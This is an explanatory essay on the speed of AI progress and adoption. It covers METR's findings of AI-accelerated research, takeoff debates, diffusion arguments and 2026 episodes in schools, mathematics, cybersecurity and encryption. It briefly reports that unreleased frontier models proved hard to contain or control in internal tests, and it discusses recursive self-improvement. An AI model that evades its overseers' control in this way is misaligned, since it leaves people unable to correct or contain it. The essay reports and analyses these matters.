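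Kavukcuoglu may not have been contradicting the October report. AI can contribute a great deal to new models without speeding up progress if the models are also getting harder to improve and the lab would otherwise have slowed down. A lab can also release models more often without improving them faster. Or the situation may have changed in the weeks between the two statements. The statements also had different audiences. A safety report that found acceleration would have alarmed regulators, while an interview about rapid progress might please investors. The October report is better evidence because the company had to measure something to write it.

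Anthropic and Google DeepMind may both be right about themselves. METR's lower figure for the whole industry could mean that some companies have sped up and others haven't. If so, how surprised people are by the next advance may depend on which company they have been watching.

### Models that the public cannot see

AI companies finish training their models weeks or months before release and may never release some of them. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and found them hard to contain or control in internal tests.

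Secrecy can make steady progress look like a jump. If a company improves its models at a constant rate but holds them back for a year, its customers see no improvement for a year and then get a year's progress in one day. If the company progresses twice as fast throughout that year, they get what would have been two years' progress at the old rate.

Looking only at public models can also hide a change in speed. Mowshowitz writes that someone who did so could argue that Anthropic made one large step with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out, and says that including the latest ones raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the figures, so the stronger point is that the internal models make it less likely that a single large step explains the progress.

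How AI companies use their models privately may matter more than the models themselves. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. That is a rough figure from a social media post, but a company can certainly set thousands of agents to work on one problem while an ordinary customer can afford only a few, so an outsider who uses the same model could still badly misjudge what it can do.

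A technology developed in secret can surprise the world, as the atomic bomb did in 1945. The American government already knew it had the bomb, but most people learned that such weapons existed from the news about Hiroshima. AI companies are much worse at keeping secrets. Their employees talk to reporters, and the companies publish safety reports and have good reason to advertise what their products can do. A surprise on that scale is therefore less likely, unless companies decide to keep their best models for internal use only.

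### The case for gradual progress

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have long argued that AI is unlikely to go from modestly useful to superhuman in a single leap. Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky on their shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a small team might find a few deep insights and build a machine that quickly improved itself beyond anyone's control. Hanson replied that most innovation comes from a great many small improvements that people make in different places and then copy, buy or steal from each other. He argued that a single project rarely gets far ahead of the rest of the world because most of the knowledge it uses comes from elsewhere.

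The history of AI since 2012 has mostly fit Hanson's view. The leading models come from several companies that use similar methods and overtake one another every few months, and building them has taken enormous amounts of data and computing as well as insight. But METR's finding is a reason for caution. If AI speeds up research more at one company than at its rivals, that company may pull away from them, and it can share less of what it learns.

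In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. People will use that one, and it will already have sped things up before the better one arrives. He therefore expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

Yudkowsky's side has often cited human evolution as a counterexample. Human brains are only about three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but only humans have built cities. Christiano replies that evolution did not select for skill with technology, so it left large gains unexploited. AI companies, he argues, are trying very hard to produce useful machines and will take each gain as soon as they can. AI Impacts' data mildly support this reply, because jumps were more common in secondary features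 of products, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well a technology did its main job. The atomic bomb is the major exception, since its designers were trying to make a powerful explosive.

"Gradual" is a misleading word for what either of them expects, and both views leave a legislature very little time to respond. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19% a year, faster than any large economy has sustained. Hanson has written that the next great change in the economy might make it double in weeks or months. Farming and then industry also sped up growth, though on a smaller scale. He expects the gains to come quickly but to be spread across many firms and people.

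The evidence so far favours Hanson and Christiano over people who expect a single enormous jump. METR found a faster rate of progress, not a jump, but Grace noticed that the two often occur together. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those, at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, people who see a sudden advance in AI should expect more fast progress to follow.

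### Would anyone recognise the warning?

Yudkowsky argues in his fire-alarm essay that there will be no agreed sign that human-level AI is close, so people can't safely ignore the subject until one appears. He argues that even the people who make a breakthrough often can't tell that it is near. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

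Yudkowsky picked these cases because they ended in surprise, so they can't show how often experts fail to see an advance coming. Fermi was also less complacent than he sounds, because he gave a 10% chance that a bomb was possible. According to Leo Szilard, when Fermi called this a remote possibility, the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". A 10% chance would have been good reason for a government to prepare without waiting for an alarm.

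The essay offers a better test of whether experts would see an advance coming. At a conference in early 2017, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them suggested scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best programs at the time scored 50% or 60%. The prediction held for two years, but language models passed 80% later in 2019. The researchers had talked confidently about the distant future, but they were much less sure about predictions that would soon be tested.

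In her 2021 reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace doubts that alarms are as important as Yudkowsky suggests, because people often ignore real ones and societies deal with many slow problems that have no alarm. Evidence can build up, a few respected people can speak first, and others can follow. This is closer to what has happened with AI, where public concern has grown in several steps since ChatGPT and no single event has settled the matter.

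METR's November report is about as close to an alarm as the field has had so far. In it, independent evaluators with unusual access quantified the acceleration, and Mowshowitz writes that many people now expect powerful AI sooner as a result. Their surprise puzzled him, since AI companies had been saying much the same thing for months. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

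The warning was still open to doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, so people could disagree about whether a threshold had been crossed even when it was written in advance. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even as measuring them becomes more important. Anyone reluctant to believe in the acceleration can point to the redactions, the wide range of estimates and Google DeepMind's finding from the month before.

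## How fast a new capability changes society

METR measured how fast AI was improving inside one company. An advance there affects other people only once somebody uses it, which can take an afternoon or several decades. If it takes decades, people have time to adapt even to a very sudden advance, and having dismissed AI beforehand harms them much less.

### From the laboratory to everyday use

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its invention into everyday use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of an AI method from the development of products that use it, people's decisions to adopt those products, and the wider changes that follow. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example. A new language model is an invention, but somebody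 still has to build a legal research tool on it, and law firms have to start using the tool.

In a 2024 post on their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan listed five obstacles to turning a model into a product: cost, reliability, privacy, security and interface design. Customers would abandon an AI travel agent that booked the right destination only 90% of the time. Models have become much cheaper and more reliable since then, but a company that wants an assistant to read people's email still has to persuade them to allow it.

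Chatbot users can get a new model on the day of its release. By contrast, people who wanted the internet in the 1990s often waited years for computers to become affordable, and learned to use it gradually as connections improved. Many chatbot users ignore new models, though. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), almost a year after ChatGPT first offered step-by-step reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A habit that looks like a deep barrier to adoption can therefore disappear when a company changes a default setting.

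Organisations usually take longer. In a conversation with the publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan calls adaptation the slowest step and compares AI with the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one central engine, and owners who simply replaced it with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory.

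Firms have similar trouble with AI. In interviews for the OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence*, organisations that help firms adopt AI said that managers often can't tell whether it will pay for itself and underestimate how much of the firm they will have to change. Many firms also lack skilled staff and usable data, and some hold back because they don't know what future regulations will require.

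Public institutions can be even slower. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

### How much people use AI in 2026

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely because they measure different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. The finance company Ramp, which can see what its customers buy, found that 55.9% of the American businesses in its sample paid for an AI product in September.

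Individuals have taken up AI quickly. Three in four American adults have used generative AI, up from 45% two years earlier, and 30% use it every day, according to CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports that 44% of workers in a European Central Bank survey used AI at least weekly and about 18% used it daily.

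Employed Americans still spend little of their working time using generative AI. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports national tracker figures for May, when 45.2% used it for their jobs, up from 40.7% six months earlier. It accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours and saved an estimated 2.2% of working hours. That is about 21 minutes saved for every hour of use, or 53 minutes in a 40-hour week when averaged over all workers, including non-users.

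AI's effects on firms were small at the start of 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not changed employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. For most of the three years before the survey, AI could not carry out long tasks on its own, so the executives' answers are weak evidence of how the agents of late 2026 affect firms.

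Large companies are now adopting those agents faster than small ones. In McKinsey's survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*), 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Almost a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the software itself with AI coding tools. A software company can therefore lose sales to AI even if it doesn't use AI itself.

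### A slow example and an immediate one

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors can treat if they catch it early, but its symptoms are easy to mistake for something else. In November 2018 the emergency department at Duke University's health system began using Sepsis Watch, a neural network that looks for early signs. Hao (2023) writes that it took three and a half years to develop. The team had to digitise health records, analyse 32 million data points and design a simple interface, and much of the effort was social and emotional work.

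If the analysis took one of those years and a better AI had done it in a day, the tool would still have taken two and a half years. Another hospital, with different records and staff, would probably have to repeat much of the remaining work.

Medicine as a whole has also been slow to adopt AI. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) notes that the US National Institutes of Health sponsored the first workshop on AI in medicine in 1975. In 2022, the American regulator authorised 91 medical devices that use AI. Slow diffusion explains only part of this delay, because for much of that time the technology wasn't good enough.

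A cyberattack needs almost none of these steps. Suppose an AI model can find a flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations use, and write code to exploit it. One criminal with access to the model could start attacking the same day. The program's supplier would have to write a fix, and then each organisation would have to install it. If half of the remaining organisations installed it each month, 1,250 would still be exposed after three months. The attacker doesn't have to train staff or satisfy a regulator, and the tool doesn't have to be reliable, because an attack that fails nine times in ten may still be profitable.

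Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can use a new capability without waiting for organisations to adopt it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they base their argument about misuse on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Software that automatically finds security flaws has outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download it. Defenders have benefited because they have better access to their own systems and can search them first. This is encouraging for large technology companies, but Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended.

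For some kinds of harm, one person with access to an AI isn't enough. To make a biological weapon, a person who has learned the theory from an AI would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each of these harder to get. Some effects that don't require wide adoption are beneficial or mixed. A mathematician can publish an AI's proof as soon as someone has checked it, and an AI company can use its own model for research without selling it to anyone.

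People who dismissed AI may have years to catch up with changes that depend on hospitals and offices adopting it, but they would have little or no time to prepare for an attack that one capable user could carry out with it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They expect AI to change society slowly even if it keeps improving rapidly. Interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, which they found strange because their argument never depended on AI progress stalling.

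One view starts from the premise that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it. On this view, a company can make a large advance in its laboratory, and for a while nothing else changes. The delay gives firms, regulators and users many opportunities to influence what happens next.

They then argue that better models cannot remove most obstacles to deployment, because those obstacles lie outside the models. Earlier software has already made the easy savings, so the parts of a job that AI speeds up are often not the ones that cause delays. The remaining delays may come from a legal requirement or the need for somebody's approval. In law and science, they add, competition can cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer arguments, for example, neither client is better off.

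These limits are strictest where mistakes do the most harm. Most American doctors in a survey by their professional association said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. In 2024 about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice suits, professional codes and device regulations discourage doctors from handing decisions over to AI. The survey is two years old, so doctors may rely on AI more now, but better models don't by themselves weaken those deterrents.

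Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will take decades to transform the economy and that people can stay in control of it. They call this their median outcome and give no probabilities.

They prefer a policy of resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Their 2026 essay contrasts this with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation works to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they think rivals can match the best models within months, so restrictions would gain little time and would have to become ever more severe. They would rather governments paid people to report software flaws, helped hospitals and schools test their defences, and screened orders for synthetic DNA.

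But resilience depends on the same slow institutions that delay AI's economic effects. The US government would have to pass laws, provide money and coordinate many agencies to build it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the government's record is "underwhelming". If attackers can use a new ability at once and defenders need several years of legislation, slow diffusion through the economy gives defenders no extra time.

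### MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for a compressed century

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the non-profit Forethought, expect the obstacles to matter much less once AI can do research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI would then probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten.

They estimated that the number of AI workers of a given ability that the world could run was growing about 25-fold a year, because models were becoming roughly ten times as efficient to run and the computing power available for running them was growing 2.5-fold. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. They call the AI growth 600 times faster, comparing an annual rise of 2,400% with one of 4%. Measured by how often each number doubles, AI growth is about 80 times faster.

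This growth matters most once AI contributes as much as all human researchers together, because AI then soon accounts for nearly all of the research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider two scenarios for the decade after that point:

| Yearly growth | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of methods | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
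| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | About 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

They use a standard economic model to estimate how much research effort must grow to produce a century of progress in a decade. Because ideas get harder to find and researchers partly duplicate each other's work, it must grow at least 600-fold. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply it by ten to allow for slow physical experiments, which gives 10,000-fold. Even in their conservative scenario, the growth in research effort is a thousand times larger than this.

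That allowance for experiments is probably the weakest step. A drug trial doesn't finish sooner because more researchers are thinking about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computing and simulation could raise the average rate of progress by themselves, and that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of work into planning the most useful experiments. But in a footnote they try a more pessimistic model, in which extra researchers soon have almost nothing useful to do except wait. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that under this model their case "no longer seems clear".

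"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes the events of 1925 to 2025 as if they had happened in ten years. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the White House would have chosen a much riskier course.

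People can't think or negotiate ten times as fast just because technology advances ten times as fast, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. A speedup in technology would therefore do more than make the same history happen faster. In 2020, a key American meeting on the first Covid-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the vaccine's maker announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give at least 15 days' notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to a century in which technology advances normally but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

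MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could leave some of the resulting problems to a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, provided it reliably did what people wanted. They think other problems can't wait. New weapons could arrive before such an AI does. Countries may agree to share power while nobody knows which of them will lead in AI, but the eventual leader would have less reason to agree afterwards. Slow institutions also take years to reform, so somebody has to start before the reforms are urgent.

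### Where they disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, think institutions adapt slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to slow AI's impact, because most of its effects have to pass through firms, hospitals and courts. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the technology to advance faster than institutions can adapt. Each pair is right about some effects, since a hospital can decline to use an AI tool for sepsis but can't opt out of a cyberattack. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many of AI's important effects need the cooperation of slow institutions.

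Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more directly with MacAskill and Moorhouse about whether AI could remove the obstacles to its own use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls this question "the diffusion crux". Narayanan and Kapoor say AI can't remove these obstacles by improving its own design. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to design robots and manage the people who build them. They add that a country that waived its planning rules to grow as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry, which would put pressure on other countries. History supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change the economy. But none of those technologies could learn a job or work out how to fit into an organisation, so history is a weaker guide to an AI that could.

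A disappointing new model should not change either pair's mind, and Narayanan and Kapoor say an impressive one shouldn't change theirs. But they name some things that would count against their view. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also admit in their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". It would also be strong evidence against their view if hospitals handed diagnosis over to AI within a year or two of it becoming good enough.

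One of their supporting judgements, made in 2025, was that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That already looks weaker, because METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a partial form of it had begun by autumn 2026. Narayanan said in the same talk that he was not very worried about it. His view is consistent with the guide's argument that faster research would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, and this year's figures on working hours and productivity give it some support.

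MacAskill and Moorhouse have also kept their position. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* states that AI is already accelerating innovation and may soon be as capable as human scientists. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* includes a March 2026 piece by the two on concrete preparedness projects.

Their forecast is harder to test now, because the compressed decade begins only after AI matches human research effort, and they allow for a further delay of a few years. Executives' reports of no productivity gains in 2026 are therefore very weak evidence against it. The evidence would be much stronger if AI did nearly all the thinking in research for several years while medicines, materials and machines kept improving at about the old rate. AI's recent results in mathematics fit the forecast but don't do much to confirm it, because proofs don't require clinical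 trials, factories or permits.

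## What being unprepared has looked like since 2022

Nobody can yet test how institutions would cope with a century of progress in a decade, but AI has caught several groups off guard since 2022. Schools, mathematicians, people who run computer systems and people who rely on encryption had very different amounts of warning, and they also differed in what they had in place and how quickly they responded. Being surprised caused some of the harm, but some would have happened however well people had prepared.

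### Schools after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, free to anyone with an internet connection. Six months later UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, published a survey of more than 450 schools and universities. Fewer than 10% had institutional policies or formal guidance on generative AI, according to UNESCO's announcement, which infoDOCKET (2023) reprinted. DJS Research's *Less than 10% of educational institutions have formal guidance on generative AI* (2023) adds that the institutions belonged to UNESCO's own networks. They probably follow international education policy more closely than most, so the share among all schools may have been even lower.

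A few people had predicted the spread of chatbots. In Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, hundreds of millions of people were using them by 2026, and GPT-3 had been writing passable prose since 2020. But GPT-3 was used mainly by programmers, and a forecast that chatbots will be popular is little use to a head teacher until somebody works out how they will affect homework.

Schools already had rules against plagiarism, and many had software that looked for copied passages. A chatbot writes a new text each time, so the software has no original to find. The rules also gave teachers no guidance on honest uses, such as asking a chatbot to explain a proof.

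UN Geneva's *UNESCO unveils new AI roadmap for classrooms* (2023) describes the first global meeting of education ministers on chatbots in classrooms, which UNESCO held in May 2023. The discussion showed that governments were still working out their policies. GovTech reports that UNESCO published 48 pages of guidance in September, nine months after ChatGPT came out. That is quick for an international body, but pupils who were in their last year of school when ChatGPT came out had already left.

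The survey is more than three years old, so it doesn't show how many schools have rules today. A school with rules may still be unprepared, because guidance it wrote in 2023 for a program that answers questions may not cover an agent that can work through an online course by itself.

The World Economic Forum (2024) warned that schools without guidance ran a greater risk of privacy breaches, uneven discipline and poor use of the technology. These were risks, not measured harms, but a single page of rules could have reduced them. The rules could have barred teachers from pasting pupils' records into a chatbot and specified what help students had to declare. A school could have written such a page in 2021 without knowing when a good chatbot would arrive. But no rule could have kept the take-home essay as reliable evidence of what a student can write alone. To get that evidence, schools would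 have had to change how they examine students, which takes much more work than writing a policy.

### Mathematicians and the October results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Bregman quotes mathematicians who wrote of "disorientation and bewilderment", grief and disgust. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a winner of the Fields Medal, the subject's highest prize, wrote, "The shock is immense. I am paralyzed." Bregman was arguing for panic and so had good reason to pick the strongest reactions, but routine work is unlikely to impress a Fields medallist.

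Earlier in the year Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, had thought mathematics was quite safe, because he had not seen a language model come up with a genuinely new idea. Younger mathematicians were less confident. Three MIT researchers, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

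Almost all of them answered before 6 October, so the release can't explain their answers. They had already noticed what AI could do and were reconsidering their careers. The size of the October release still shocked people, but many of those with the most to lose had seen the direction AI was taking.

The survey is a limited measure of harm. On average, fewer than five people per institution responded, and worried people may have been more likely to respond. Someone whose chance of staying had slipped from 60% to 55% counted the same as someone whose chance had collapsed. People who expect to leave may also end up staying.

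Mathematicians were better prepared than teachers in one respect, because they can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, and software can do some of the checking. But software can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody understands it. If a specialist needed a week to understand each paper, 700 papers would take one specialist more than 13 years, or 150 specialists nearly five weeks.

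Universities could have decided in advance what a doctoral thesis has to demonstrate once an AI can solve its central problem, and guaranteed funding for students whose problem an AI solved halfway through their degree. This would have spared some people real trouble, but it would not have preserved the satisfaction or career advantage of solving a famous problem first. For anyone who mainly wanted to know the answers, the release was good news.

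### Software flaws and hurried repairs

People who run computer systems had the clearest warning. In June 2026, a body representing the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned leaders and businesses about AI-powered attacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The body told boards that having security controls was not enough and that they had to be confident the controls would work in a real incident.

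In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and more than 100 other companies gave a similar warning in an open letter. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the companies thought organisations had only months to prepare, and that hospitals and water plants were among those at risk. Some of the companies were building the models they warned about, and some sell security, so they had a stake in the matter. The Inquirer (2026) notes that the companies also expected AI to help defenders repair weaknesses.

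Those repairs can also cause failures, because a patch, a small change that removes a flaw from a program, can break something else. Suppose each patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage. An organisation that installs 20 a year has an 18% chance of at least one outage. If AI finds ten times as many flaws and the organisation installs 200 patches, the chance rises to 87%. To get back to 18%, each patch would have to be about ten times safer. More testing would help, but it would also give attackers more time to use the flaw.

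Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Many people suspected AI, but Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

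The Associated Press found an indirect connection to AI. Organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and hurried patching can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. If that is correct, the agency's response to a threat caused the outage, without any attack.

Earlier preparation could have made that kind of failure less likely. An organisation can test patches on a copy of its systems, install each patch on a few machines first, and replace old equipment that staff are afraid to touch. Planning for AI would probably not have prevented the grounding of flights, since no known evidence connects it with AI, but a spare network would have helped whatever the cause.

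### A defence built for quantum computers

Encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to undo. In RSA, a computer multiplies two very large prime numbers, and an attacker has to recover them from their product. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different calculation with the same property. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could undo both quickly. Nobody has built one that large, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already published replacements. The main ones rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

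On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had discovered weaknesses in some of the internet's encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they had been there all along. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that NIST's new standards were not affected.

#### Who knew, and when

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described an AI-found attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The next day the programmer Simon Willison quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its cryptographic algorithms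 (Willison (2026)).

Specialists were still startled on 2 December, when the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier was also surprised, and noted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that the replacement algorithms are all relatively new.

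Most people who had to act on the warning did not know which algorithms were weak, but some organisations knew more. The AI companies had told the US government first. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, saying that Cloudflare had received a briefing. British officials confirmed that the discovery was real.

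They therefore had to guess. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the wording of the official advice that the most common elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", but that RSA might remain usable for a while. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) supports his inference about RSA. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) linked the advice to a different Anthropic result, about lattices, which the companies later said was unrelated.

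Publishing the method would have helped attackers before defenders could act, but keeping it secret made it harder for defenders to decide what to replace first. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) called panic "an expensive way to do major IT upgrades". Other experts urged calm, telling Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still change quickly.

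#### Why the preparation carried over

Many preparations were already in place when the warning came. The US government has to buy quantum-resistant products for its national security systems from 1 January 2027. An executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and Google had set itself a deadline of 2029. An organisation that had completely replaced its old algorithms by 2 December had nothing more to do about these weaknesses.

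This worked because quantum computers and the AI findings threaten the same calculation in the system, and planners had replaced it. Restricting exports of quantum hardware, or waiting until a quantum computer was nearly ready, would not have protected against a weakness that somebody could exploit without one.

The timetable carried over less well because planners had set its dates with quantum computers in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now but have moved their deadline to the first half of 2027. The NSA (2026) warns that some equipment has cryptography built into its hardware, so owners may have to replace the whole device. Organisations that bought such equipment recently will pay for any replacement, however quickly they act.

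Changing encryption algorithms sooner can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, and the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If a message has to stay secret for ten years and its sender changes algorithms in 2030, the last message under the old system must withstand attack until 2040. Finishing the change in mid-2027 would bring that date forward to mid-2037. Digital signatures are different, because an attacker who learns to forge one in 2030 can't use it to log in to a bank in 2026.

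Luck also played some part in where AI found the weaknesses. On 16 November Anthropic had shared its results on lattices with several cryptographers. The results include a new way for a quantum computer to attack the kind of lattice that NIST's main standards use. Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that at today's key sizes this attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The new attack matters because the computation it needs would grow much more slowly with the size of the problem than in an exponential-time attack, where doubling the size squares the computation. Larger keys would therefore add less protection than cryptographers had believed.

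If AI had found a practical attack on lattices instead, the most diligent organisations would have recently moved to the weaker system. The review group still recommends the change, but encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each method had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 400. The group also recommends designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one method, because a replacement algorithm could also fall to an attack nobody has thought of.

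### Washington in autumn 2026

By September 2026 the American government had heard from the Five Eyes alliance and from more than 100 companies. On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Twenty days later he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI.

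The president's later remarks on regulation were mixed. Early in November he said he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

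The "hoax" remark and the task force were about partly different things, so the move from one to the other doesn't necessarily show a change of mind. A person can think that AI won't destroy humanity and still want to stop hackers from using it. The executive order on encryption also came before the "hoax" remark, so the administration was preparing for one technical danger while its head was dismissing another.

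By 4 December, Congress had passed no law on the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status or sponsor | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
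| FRONTIER Act | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
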